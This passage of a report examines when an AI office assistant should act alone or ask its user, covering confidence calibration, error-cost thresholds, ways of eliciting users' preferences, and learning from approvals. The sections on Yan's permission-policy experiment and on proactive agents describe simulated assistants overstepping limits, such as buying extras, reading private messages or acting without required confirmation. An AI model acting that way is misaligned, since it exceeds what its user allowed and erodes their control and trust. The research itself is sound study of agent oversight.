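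GPT-5-mini seemed to be an exception because its errors cancelled out in the average, as they did for Ana's orders and emails, but in a real model and on a larger scale. Its average self-estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%. In individual conditions, though, the self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low, for some of the loans, to 27 points too high, for some of the Wikipedia comments.

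DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the models' behaviour by telling a model that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, letting it reason longer, or doing both. With that ratio the best threshold is 0.75, so they could score each choice as right or wrong. The table gives the share of right choices with the signal present.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
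| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. With more reasoning, it predicted better but escalated less, so it too often acted when it should have asked. Both changes together helped a great deal, although even GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. After fine-tuning, the model made the right choice every time in eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. The tests included the film data, which it had never seen in training.

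When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% average overstates how well the model chose without the signal, because at most of the six cost ratios the right choice does not depend on the exact accuracy. If an error costs fifty times as much as a question, for example, the model should ask a person at either 75% or 85% accuracy. At a cost ratio of 4, where the 75% threshold is at the edge of the made-up range, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

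A model can learn the escalation rule, but learning it doesn't reveal how often the model is right. In these experiments, that figure came from a count of similar past cases. An office assistant would need the same kind of count for each type of decision it handles, such as orders and billing disputes.

### Differences between kinds of work

How well confidence works as a trigger also depends on the type of task. One small test of confidence gating, which sends low-confidence decisions to a person, covered 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The decisions came from three question-answering benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. Confidence was a useful guide on the structured questions but not much help on the software tasks. Because the test covered only two models and one software benchmark, the contrast is more reliable than the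 exact figures. A comparison with repeated sampling used only 110 decisions, too few to settle which method is better.

Stronger models had the same trouble with software. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harder programming tasks to agents built on three models. Another agent built on the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the shares of solutions that were correct were 35%, 22% and 27%. The AUROC values, in the same order, were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, all close to chance.

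Kaddour and colleagues also recalibrated the GPT estimates, which cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so a threshold would be no better at picking out the faulty solutions. A developer who checked only calibration would miss this problem. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs seemed to improve discrimination for Gemini and Claude, though with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

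*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on a simulated customer service benchmark, but not on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models than in older ones. Routine supply orders are probably closer to the customer service tasks, so a threshold may work better for them than for unusual requests.

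Some apparent overconfidence comes from faulty labels. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. It would also look overconfident if Ana refused a correct order by mistake. Of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, calibration improved more than most of their other measures.

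How well a confidence threshold works can depend on the model, even when the task is the same. *Cheap When Confident* compares Claude and Pixtral on geometry questions, where their accuracy was nearly the same. On wrong answers, Claude's average confidence was 0.70 and Pixtral's was 0.94. Keeping only the 40% of answers in which Claude was most confident raised its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.86. Pixtral gave 63% of its answers the same top score, so no threshold could keep fewer than that, and its accuracy never rose above 0.75.

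### Familiarity with a type of decision

Ben's disputed bill scored 0.92 with no earlier disputes to support the score, while a toner order with the same score might have hundreds of similar orders to support it. A developer can record familiarity separately from the score, as the number of reviewed cases of that type and how much the new case differs from them.

To measure distance, the developer can describe each order by its supplier, item and price, or convert each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The developer can then, for example, average a new case's distances from the five nearest reviewed cases. A count of reviewed cases can be misleading on its own. If Ana has approved 200 orders for toner and gloves and the assistant now proposes ordering a laboratory freezer, the count for "orders" is high, but none of those orders is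 much like the new one.

A count of past cases is a good warning sign when the problem is a lack of data. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, found this with a system that predicts film ratings, by withholding the predictions that had the fewest past ratings behind them. For users the system had never seen, withholding up to a quarter of the predictions reduced the typical error on the rest from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When the system learned from older ratings and predicted later ones, the error first fell from 1.027 to 1.021 and then rose to 1.035 as more predictions were withheld, which was worse than withholding them at random. Doku attributes this to change over time, which a large number of old ratings does not reveal. If Ana's office moves to a new building with different printers, her 200 approved orders may also be a poor guide, so recent cases should count for more.

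Familiarity also helps distinguish an ambiguous case from one unlike anything the assistant has seen. Suppose Ana writes "order more gloves" and has bought medium and large equally often in 200 past orders. The assistant knows this type of decision well, and its score of 0.5 for medium is accurate. Another 200 orders would probably not help, but asking Ana which size she wants would. With Ben's disputed bill, the request may be clear, but the assistant lacks experience. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

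Lin and colleagues note that an agent should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but look something up or hand the decision over when it lacks knowledge. A single score cannot show which response is right, and the standard way of separating ambiguity from lack of knowledge, by comparing many plausible versions of a model, is hard to apply to one finished language model. A count and a distance are crude substitutes, but they take little compute. If the score is low and there are many similar cases, the request is probably ambiguous. If there are few or none, even a high score deserves little trust.

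### What a short record can show

How many reviewed cases are enough? Suppose the assistant has handled 20 billing disputes without an error. If its true error rate is e, the probability of 20 right decisions in a row is (1 − e)^20. At an error rate of 14%, that probability is still about 5%. So after 20 cases without an error, a developer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. For n cases without an error, the general formula is:

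**highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For more than about 20 cases, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Reviewed cases, no errors | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ana's threshold of 0.75 for orders allows an error rate of 25%, and 11 orders without an error are enough to show that the rate is lower. Her threshold of 0.95 for email allows 5%, and showing that the rate is lower takes 59 emails without an error, or 93 with one error. Decisions where mistakes are more serious have higher thresholds, so they need longer records.

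Showing that a confidence score is badly overconfident takes much less evidence than showing that it is safe. If the true error rate were 5%, five or more errors in 20 emails would occur by chance less than once in 300 tries, so even a record that short can be enough to detect the problem.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the reviewer catches every error. Twenty replies in one long dispute with one client are closer to a single case than to twenty. Dey and colleagues had the same problem in their test for hidden errors, where several answers to one question tended to share mistakes, so they treated each question, rather than each answer, as one case. A developer who checks 20 types with 95% confidence for each should also expect that about one of the limits could be wrong.

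### Repairing the scores

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the scores for each type of decision separately. The developer fits one conversion for orders and another for emails, so that a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.97 for an order and 0.77 for an email. With a single threshold of 0.90, the assistant would then place the order and ask about the email, so the developer may not need a second threshold if mistakes of both types are about equally serious.

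*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) offers some evidence for correcting scores within groups. It studies language models that judge which of two answers is better, and counts only groups with at least 30 comparisons for calibration. One method of correcting scores within groups reduced calibration error more than both methods that ignored groups, in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Two other group methods did not always do so. Their failures were mostly on the two smallest datasets, as one would expect if dividing the data leaves too few cases in each group.

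Even thirty labelled cases can take a long time to collect. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that each one can require a full run of the agent, with its tools, and a person to judge the result. Dividing emails by both type and score leaves fewer cases in each group.

A developer can stretch a short record by borrowing from similar types. If the assistant got r of n billing disputes right, and g is the share it got right across similar types of email, a simple combined estimate is:

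**estimate = (r + m × g) / (n + m)**

Here m is the number of cases that the similar types count for. Suppose the assistant has got all five billing disputes right, g is 0.77 and m is 20. The estimate is (5 + 15.4) / 25, or about 0.82, whereas the five cases alone would give an implausible 1.00. If the assistant later has 95 right out of 100, the estimate is 0.92, and its record on billing disputes counts for far more than its record on the similar types.

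The method's weak point is the developer's choice of which types to treat as similar. An assistant could be excellent at confirming meetings but poor at answering billing disputes, even though both are client emails. Pooling the two could hide the errors in the disputes, just as Ana's orders hid the errors in her emails. The more the types differ, the smaller m should be.

A new type of decision has no record to calibrate against, so the safest policy is to ask by default. The assistant asks about every billing dispute, whatever the score, until the record is long enough. Each question also adds a labelled case, which the assistant would not get by acting alone. Waiting for the 95% limit is a cautious version of this policy. A developer who cares only about average results could stop much sooner. If every error rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, the expected error rate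 after n right decisions in a row is 1/(n + 2), which reaches Ana's 5% for email after 18 cases instead of 59. For orders, it reaches 25% after only two. The extra cases protect against a lucky start, and they are probably worth collecting for email.

Some types of decision come up too rarely to build up a useful record. If Ana's office renews its lease once a year, the assistant would need eleven years to match the record required for a toner order, so always asking about leases makes more sense than using any threshold.

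## Finding out which errors a person will tolerate

The developer can learn from a long enough record how often the assistant gets each type of decision wrong, but has to find out from Ana and Ben how much those mistakes matter. So far the developer has assumed that a careless email is as bad for Ana as twenty interruptions. Suppose she says that fifty is closer, and Ben gives two figures of his own. With one interruption as the unit, the formula 1 − I/E then gives four different thresholds.

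| Person and decision type | Cost of an error | Best threshold | Effect of a fixed 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, orders | 4 | 0.75 | asks too often |
| Ana, emails | 50 | 0.98 | asks too seldom |
| Ben, orders | 20 | 0.95 | asks too seldom |
| Ben, emails | 10 | 0.90 | right |

With a fixed threshold of 0.90, the assistant still asks Ana about orders it should just place, such as the toner order that scored 0.85. Her new figure for email makes the opposite mistake, acting without asking, more serious. If a reply to one of her clients scores 0.93, the assistant sends it, although the expected harm is equivalent to 0.07 × 50 = 3.5 interruptions and asking would have interrupted her only once. Lowering the threshold would spare Ana some questions about orders, but the assistant would also send more bad emails.

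Separate thresholds for orders and emails would not be enough either, because Ana and Ben disagree about which mistake is worse. Their average penalty for a wrong order is 12, which gives a threshold of about 0.92, too strict for Ana and too loose for Ben.

### How exact the answer needs to be

People are unlikely to know their error costs precisely, so it helps to work out how much a wrong figure matters. If the true cost is E and the developer uses E′, the threshold is off by 1/E′ − 1/E. Putting this into the earlier formula for the loss from a misplaced threshold gives:

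**extra cost per decision ≈ f × (E/E′ − 1)² / (2E)**

Ben's E is 20. Suppose the scores for his orders are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that f, the share of decisions per unit of probability near the threshold, is 1. If the developer sets E to 10, Ben loses the equivalent of 2.5 interruptions per hundred orders. If the developer sets E to 40, Ben loses only about 0.6. If the developer copies Ana's figure of 4, Ben loses 40.

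So an answer within a factor of two is usually good enough, and a developer who is unsure should round the error cost up. Rounding up leads to more questions, though, and the formula assumes that Ben answers the hundredth as carefully as the first.

### Asking directly

The obvious method is to ask Ana how many interruptions she would accept to prevent one wrong order. It takes a minute, but people tend to know which of two errors is worse without knowing by how much. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people whether it was worse for a program to miss a cancer or to raise a false alarm. All ten had a clear answer, but none could say with full confidence how much worse it was.

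Asking people for the threshold itself seems to produce even less accurate answers. Doctors who suspect tuberculosis but can't confirm it have to decide how probable the disease must be before they treat it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews five studies of this threshold. Most doctors said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at 2% to 3%. In one study, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5%. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%, almost the same as the 2.7% calculated from published figures, so they had estimated the harms about right but combined them wrongly.

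This suggests that the developer should ask Ana for the costs and do the division for her. But the calculated figure may not be correct. De Rooij and colleagues note that doctors seem to count a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease, and a calculation that treats the two alike leaves this out. Ana may likewise mind the assistant sending a bad email more than its failing to send a good one.

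Other ways of asking also have problems. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, which is also about medical treatment, says that no technique has proved better than the rest. Two established ones, the standard gamble and the time trade-off, make people weigh a guaranteed outcome against a lottery or against years of life. They are slow and mentally demanding, and can give biased results. Rating scales are easier, but if Ana rates a wrong email 90 out of 100, the developer can't set a threshold unless she also rates an interruption on the same scale.

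### Comparing errors in pairs

People find it easier to say which of two things is worse, so the developer can ask only that and work out the ratio from the answers. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) proposed this for programs that sort cases into two categories, in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, and Ali and colleagues tried it on their ten participants. Each participant saw two imaginary cancer tests side by side, with the numbers of missed cancers and false alarms per hundred patients, and picked one. The software used the answers to choose the next pairs, halving the range of possible ratios each time, until the range was narrow enough.

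The ten people had the same task and information, but their answers implied very different views of how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. For one person it was 1.8 times as bad, and for two others it was 31 times as bad. Six of the ten ratios were between 6 and 7. Ali and colleagues then showed each person fifteen more pairs, and the inferred ratios predicted between 73% and 100% of the choices. It is hard to say how good that is without a simpler method to compare against.

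The developer could ask Ana to choose between two weeks. In the first, the assistant asks ten questions and makes one wrong order. In the second, it asks nothing and makes three wrong orders. If she prefers the second week, two extra wrong orders bother her less than ten questions, so one wrong order bothers her less than five questions do. The developer then lowers the ten questions to six. If she now prefers the first week, one wrong order bothers her more than three questions do. Together, these two answers put her threshold between 0.67 and 0.80.

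The method is less precise for serious errors. Given where the search stopped, the ratio of 31 could have been anything from about 20 to 63, so finding Ana's 50 for email would take more comparisons. The method also assumes that three errors are three times as bad as one, which is false if a client will forgive one careless message but not a second. The comparisons count errors without describing them, and participants in Ali and colleagues' study said the choices would have been easier with a description of the consequences.

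### Judging example cases

The developer can get that description by showing Ana a specific order or draft email and asking whether the assistant should go ahead, ask her or drop it. If she would let through an order that is 80% likely to be right but wants to see one at 70%, her error cost is between about 3.3 and 5. For email, she would have to distinguish 97% from 99%, which few people can do. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) avoids a similar problem. Doctors estimate probabilities poorly, so the method infers their thresholds from the treatments they recommend.

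A language model can write the cases. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave 388 people five minutes each to convey which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Some answered questions or judged borderline cases that GPT-4 wrote as it went along. Others wrote a paragraph or labelled ready-made examples. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements on new cases. Its questions and cases often drew out more useful information than the paragraphs or labels, and people said that answering took less effort and raised points they hadn't thought of. A current model would probably ask better questions than GPT-4 did. But the study measured what people preferred, which is easier to learn than how much they would mind an error.

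Small details in an example can greatly change the answer. In one of the tuberculosis studies, doctors in South Africa decided whether to test, treat or do neither for imaginary patients with HIV. For a hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, their choices implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if not. An example order should therefore mention whatever would matter to Ana, such as whether she can return the goods. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people deciding on an agent's permissions care whether they can undo the action. It also found that their monitoring varied with trust, time and fatigue, so Ana's answers may change during the week.

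### Writing standing rules

Standing rules settle a whole class of decisions at once, and people can write them without using numbers. Ting Yan tested how well this works in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, and counted as overreach.

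Yan compared three designs:

- Thirty-four people approved or refused every action.
- Forty-four people had an automated reviewer. A model, Claude Sonnet 5, had sorted the actions in advance, letting eight go ahead and sending ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Thirty-five people wrote rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

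The rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review, although only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time. They took 129 seconds in total, including the time spent writing the rules, against 142 for people asked to approve every action. People reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, so this feeling didn't indicate how much overreach was blocked.

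People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules left the decision for later. The 35 people faced 245 attempts at overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 back to the person, who approved 133. So of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when asked.

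The table shows how often people approved each action when the assistant asked.

| Action beyond the request | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
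| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the difference comes from who was asked. People who had chosen "never" for private information were not shown the request to read messages, so the people who answered it were a more willing group. But this can't explain most of the gap. Even counting everything the "never" rules blocked, 60% of overreach went ahead under the rules, compared with 40% when people approved every action.

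### What people say in advance and what they approve

Yan's participants had also answered two examples from each category before the day began. Among those who wrote rules, the two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases. Someone might let the assistant pay a small necessary fee but not buy an optional extra, and a single rule for "spending money" can't express that. In 53 of those 66 cases the person chose "ask", which seems sensible.

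Broad categories explain only part of this. In 22 cases people answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of them. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of these attempts without stopping any useful work. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, and "ask" let them decide case by case.

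The answer "ask" is nearly useless to a developer trying to estimate how bad an error is for a person. If Ana picks "ask" for spending, the developer learns only that she wants to see some orders, which is true whether a wrong order is as bad for her as 4 interruptions or 40.

People sometimes approved overreach actions of a kind that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. When an "ask" rule put such actions before them, they approved 24 of 56. They may have seen a use for the action once it was in front of them, or they may have been clicking through without considering it. Yan's data can't distinguish between these explanations, so it isn't clear whether a developer should believe the earlier answer or the later approval.

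Approving an overreach isn't always a failure of protection. Yan counted any action the task didn't require as overreach, even if the person was glad of it. All 31 people whose rules required their approval for the call to the airport gave it, and many may have thought the call was a good idea. On the other hand, the money and messages weren't real, so people had little reason to be careful.

The experiment is also a poor test of any single feature, because the three designs differed in who set the limits, when people made their decisions, how many prompts they saw and which actions reached them. Yan therefore can't say that the rules did worse because users wrote them, or that narrower rules, such as "allow orders under $200 from the usual supplier", would do as badly. Assignment was also not fully random, because all the late recruits went into the rules group. Among the 94 participants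 from the original random assignment, the gap between the rules and approval of every action was 25 points, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

Ana could reasonably use paired comparisons to estimate roughly how bad she finds each kind of error, then check the estimate with a few detailed examples. She can keep standing rules for cases where she is sure no score should change the answer. Her responses to real decisions can later correct both the estimate and the rules.

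### How people want to be consulted

Two people with the same error costs may still want an agent to interact with them differently. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for agents, defines 14 attributes of interaction with 31 possible settings. A user may want to confirm every action, confirm a group of related actions once, or confirm nothing. Other settings cover whether the agent asks clarifying questions all at once or one at a time, and whether it may switch tools after a failure without permission. When four models saw a sample of earlier conversation that hinted at the user's preference, their average score for respecting it rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. A language model simulated the users, so the results are evidence that agents can adapt to such differences, but they don't show that real people have them.

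Studies suggest that people differ in how often they want an agent to check with them. *Morae* (2025) tested an agent that operates software for blind and low-vision users and pauses when there is a choice to make. Participants asked for adjustable pauses, and one reported being happy to let the agent carry on but expected that others would want to stop it more often. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points, 7 preferred to do so only at the end, and 2 had no preference. A developer who followed the majority would therefore go against the preference of about one person in seven.

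*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or professional work. Ana is less willing to hand over email, so a threshold based on the average person would be too low for her. People who wanted at least some automation also described how it should work. They asked the AI to carry out the task in 48% of their answers and explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in 8.8%. The 8.8% figure probably understates the demand for approval, since people weren't asked about it.

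Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence on the other side in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people which personal data an agent could share in various situations. Each person's choices were consistent within a situation and often similar to other people's, so until Ben has a record of his own, other people's answers are a better guide than a number the developer made up. But participants also often granted too much or too little access, so even a widely shared answer may be a mistake.

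### Trust when the outcome is right

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant can lose a user's trust by making a decision alone, even when the decision is right. This report has so far treated such decisions as having no downside. Alongside Proactivity-Gym, a simulated test for agents, the paper presents a study in which 30 students and professionals read scenarios and judged the agent as if they were the user described. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to get confirmation before adding any study session to the calendar. On day 2 it asks first. On day 4 it adds a session without asking, at a free time and with every detail correct.

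Across such scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, even though its work stayed correct. The opposite change raised trust by only 1.27 points. When the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the appropriateness of its last action 4.71.

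Participants tolerated unnecessary questions more than unauthorised actions. In 68.3% of comparisons where the user had required approval, they chose an agent that asked but did imperfect work over one that did perfect work without asking. Where the user had delegated everything, only 15.0% of choices favoured an agent that did imperfect work without asking over one that did perfect work but asked needlessly. Still, one participant stopped trusting an agent that twice asked for approval after the user had told it not to.

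These were reactions to written stories, and in the calendar example the agent broke an explicit instruction the user had repeated the day before. Ben would presumably be less upset if a fixed threshold skipped a question he never asked for. The effect is still easy to include in Elkan's longer formula, which has a separate cost for acting when right. Suppose Ana considers the trust lost when the assistant orders without asking to be half as bad as an interruption, whether or not the order is correct. The cost of acting when wrong rises from 4 to 4.5, and the cost of acting when right rises from 0 to 0.5. Her threshold becomes (4.5 − 1) / (4.5 − 1 + 1 − 0.5), or 0.875 instead of 0.75. If the lost trust is as bad as a whole interruption, the threshold reaches 1 and the assistant should always ask.

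### Errors that fall on other people

Ben rates a wrong email as only as bad as 10 interruptions because he can usually repair the damage with a phone call, but that figure covers only the harm to him. Suppose the assistant is about to send a client a contract that may belong to a different client, and its score is 0.95. By Ben's figure, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 interruptions, which is less than the one interruption of asking him, so the assistant sends the email. If the mistake would also do the other client harm worth 40 interruptions, the total harm is 50 and the expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The threshold should then be 0.98, and the assistant should ask.

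Asking Ben better questions would not fix this, because he doesn't bear the client's loss and may not know how large it is. Even if he did know, his willingness to take the risk would not be the client's consent.

The same difficulty arises in medicine, where doctors set the treatment threshold and patients suffer the errors. In the Rwandan study, including cost and the doctors' regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, which would leave more sick patients untreated. In a larger study in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, including the same factors lowered the threshold from 2.9% to 2.0%. A patient's treatment could therefore depend partly on how much their doctor would regret an error.

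Sending the decision to Ben may not protect the client either, since he might approve the email. For actions that affect outsiders, the organisation can set a minimum error cost that Ana and Ben may raise but not lower. Software must first recognise those actions. Yan built a separate system that uses a model to label an agent's tools by whether they affect only the user or also other people, money or the physical world. On 100 unseen tools, it agreed with human labels 86.9% of the time, so it would mislabel about one tool in eight. The labels also don't measure how bad the harm would be. To set the minimum for client email, the organisation would have to estimate how much a misdirected contract would harm a client, ideally by asking clients.

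## Learning from a person's approvals, refusals and interventions

The assistant can set a threshold for each type of decision from how bad Ana says each error would be. It also needs the probability that she would accept a particular order or email, and her earlier replies are the most direct evidence of that. A developer can log each reply with a description of the action it was about, base the first estimate on what similar people approved, and adjust it as Ana responds.

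### What to record

In their study of data permissions, Wu and colleagues used four facts about each decision: the user's query, the tool that requested the data, the kind of data, and what the user decided. For the office assistant, the developer would add the confidence score at the time and either the supplier, price and quantity of an order or the recipient and subject of an email.

A plain yes or no loses a good deal, as these entries from Ana's record show.

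| Proposed action | Ana's response | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Toner from the usual supplier | Approved it | She accepts orders like this one |
| Forty boxes of gloves | Changed it to twenty, then approved it | Right item, wrong quantity |
| Reply to a client | Interrupted and wrote it herself | Unclear unless she gives a reason |
| Laboratory freezer | None, because a deny rule blocked the order | Nothing about her view of this order |
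| Printer paper | None, because the assistant acted alone | Very little, since she may not have noticed |

If the software saved the glove order as an approval, the assistant would probably propose forty boxes again.

### The agents of the 1990s

Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok built assistants at MIT that learned from such records. *Learning Interface Agents* (1993) describes one that sorted email and another that managed a calendar. Each stored what its user did in every situation. When a new meeting invitation arrived, the calendar agent found the most similar past situations and predicted the action with the most support among them, giving closer matches more weight.

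To measure similarity, the version of the program in Kozierok and Maes (1992), *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, described each situation using 32 features of the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's week. It then compared the five nearest situations, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well. For example, if Ana accepts nearly every meeting that her director calls, the program gives more weight to who called the meeting.

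The agent then calculated its confidence in the prediction:

**confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/N**

Here N is the number of past situations compared, and n is the number within a set distance of the new one. Of those n, n₁ had the predicted action and n₂ had a different one, with n₂ counted as at least 1. d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest situation of each kind. Suppose the five nearest orders are all within range. Ana approved four, the nearest at a distance of 1, and refused one at a distance of 2. The confidence in her approval is (1 − (1/4)/(2/1)) × 5/5, or 0.875. If she had approved every order on record but only two of the five were within range, the first factor would be 1 and the confidence would be 2/5, or 0.4. So the formula lowers the score for an unfamiliar case even if Ana has never refused anything.

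The user set two thresholds for each action. The agent suggested the action if its confidence score was above the "tell-me" threshold. If the score was also above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted alone and listed the action in a report. Maes and Kozierok suggested a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. The agent learned to predict what the user would do, but it did not adjust the thresholds. Since the score was not a probability, the user had to choose the thresholds from a graph of the agent's past predictions and its confidence in each.

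Maes presented the approach again in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, titled *Agents*, list four ways for an agent to learn: by watching the user, from the user's feedback, from explicit instructions, and by asking other agents. The approach has two conditions, both of which Ana's toner orders meet. Users must repeat their actions, or there is no pattern to learn, and they must differ from one another, or a programmer could write one set of rules for everyone.

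The early evidence was limited. Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months of meetings for simulated users. The agents came to have high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. However, Maes and Kozierok acknowledge that real people are less consistent than simulated users.

The design also handled ambiguous cases badly. Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, described a message from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool". The user filed David's messages in one folder and hockey messages in another, so the two actions had nearly equal scores, confidence was low, and the agent would probably do nothing. They added a third setting, a "bother" threshold. Before asking, their agent weighed how close the scores were, how important the actions were and how often it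 had recently interrupted the user. If the result was too low to justify an interruption, the question went into a box that the user could open later.

### A starting estimate from similar people

An agent that learns only from its own user is of little help at first. *Collaborative Interface Agents*, from the same MIT group, measured this delay using about 100 real emails from each of two graduate students. Working alone, one student's new agent needed roughly 40 examples before it could consistently make suggestions. When it could consult the other student's experienced agent, its confidence was high from the start.

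Both students saved messages from a music mailing list, but one deleted personal messages after reading them and the other filed them. Because their habits differed, the new agent also had to learn when to rely on the other agent.

Wu and colleagues used a modern version of the same idea, called collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. The method uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each request, where most cells are empty because nobody has answered everything. The software predicts a missing answer from the answers of people who responded similarly to other requests. If Ben has approved and refused much the same things as three colleagues, and all three let the assistant share their calendars, he would probably let it share his too.

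For the office assistant, the developer could simply count approvals. Suppose people whose records resemble Ana's approved eight in ten orders of a certain type. The developer can write this as a starting estimate of Beta(8, 2), a probability distribution over Ana's approval rate. Its mean is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.80, and it carries as much weight as ten of her own responses. This is the earlier formula for borrowing from similar types of decision, with m = 10 and g = 0.80, except that the borrowed cases come from other people.

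As with cases borrowed from similar types of decision, cases borrowed from other people should carry less weight when those people differ more from one another. If the developer started from Beta(80, 20), the mean would still be 0.80, but ten approvals from Ana would raise it only to 0.82.

### Updating the estimate and comparing it with the threshold

Each approval adds 1 to the first number and each refusal adds 1 to the second. If Ana approves ten orders in a row, Beta(8, 2) becomes Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 18/20, or 0.90. The 5th percentile of this distribution is about 0.77, so there is a 95% probability that her true approval rate is higher.

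The table compares the 5th percentile with two of Ana's thresholds, 0.75 for orders and 0.98 for emails, as if each type had the same starting estimate.

| Ana's responses | Estimate | Mean | 5th percentile | Enough for 0.75? | Enough for 0.98? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.57 | no | no |
| 10 approvals | Beta(18, 2) | 0.90 | 0.77 | yes | no |
| 9 approvals, 1 refusal | Beta(17, 3) | 0.85 | 0.70 | no | no |
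| 90 approvals | Beta(98, 2) | 0.98 | 0.95 | yes | no |
| 227 approvals | Beta(235, 2) | 0.99 | 0.98 | yes | yes |

After ten approvals, the assistant can place this type of order without asking. To send email without asking, it would need 227 approvals in a row, which it will almost certainly never get if Ana really objects to one email in thirty. Learning from approvals can quickly remove questions about actions where mistakes are minor, but rarely those where mistakes are serious.

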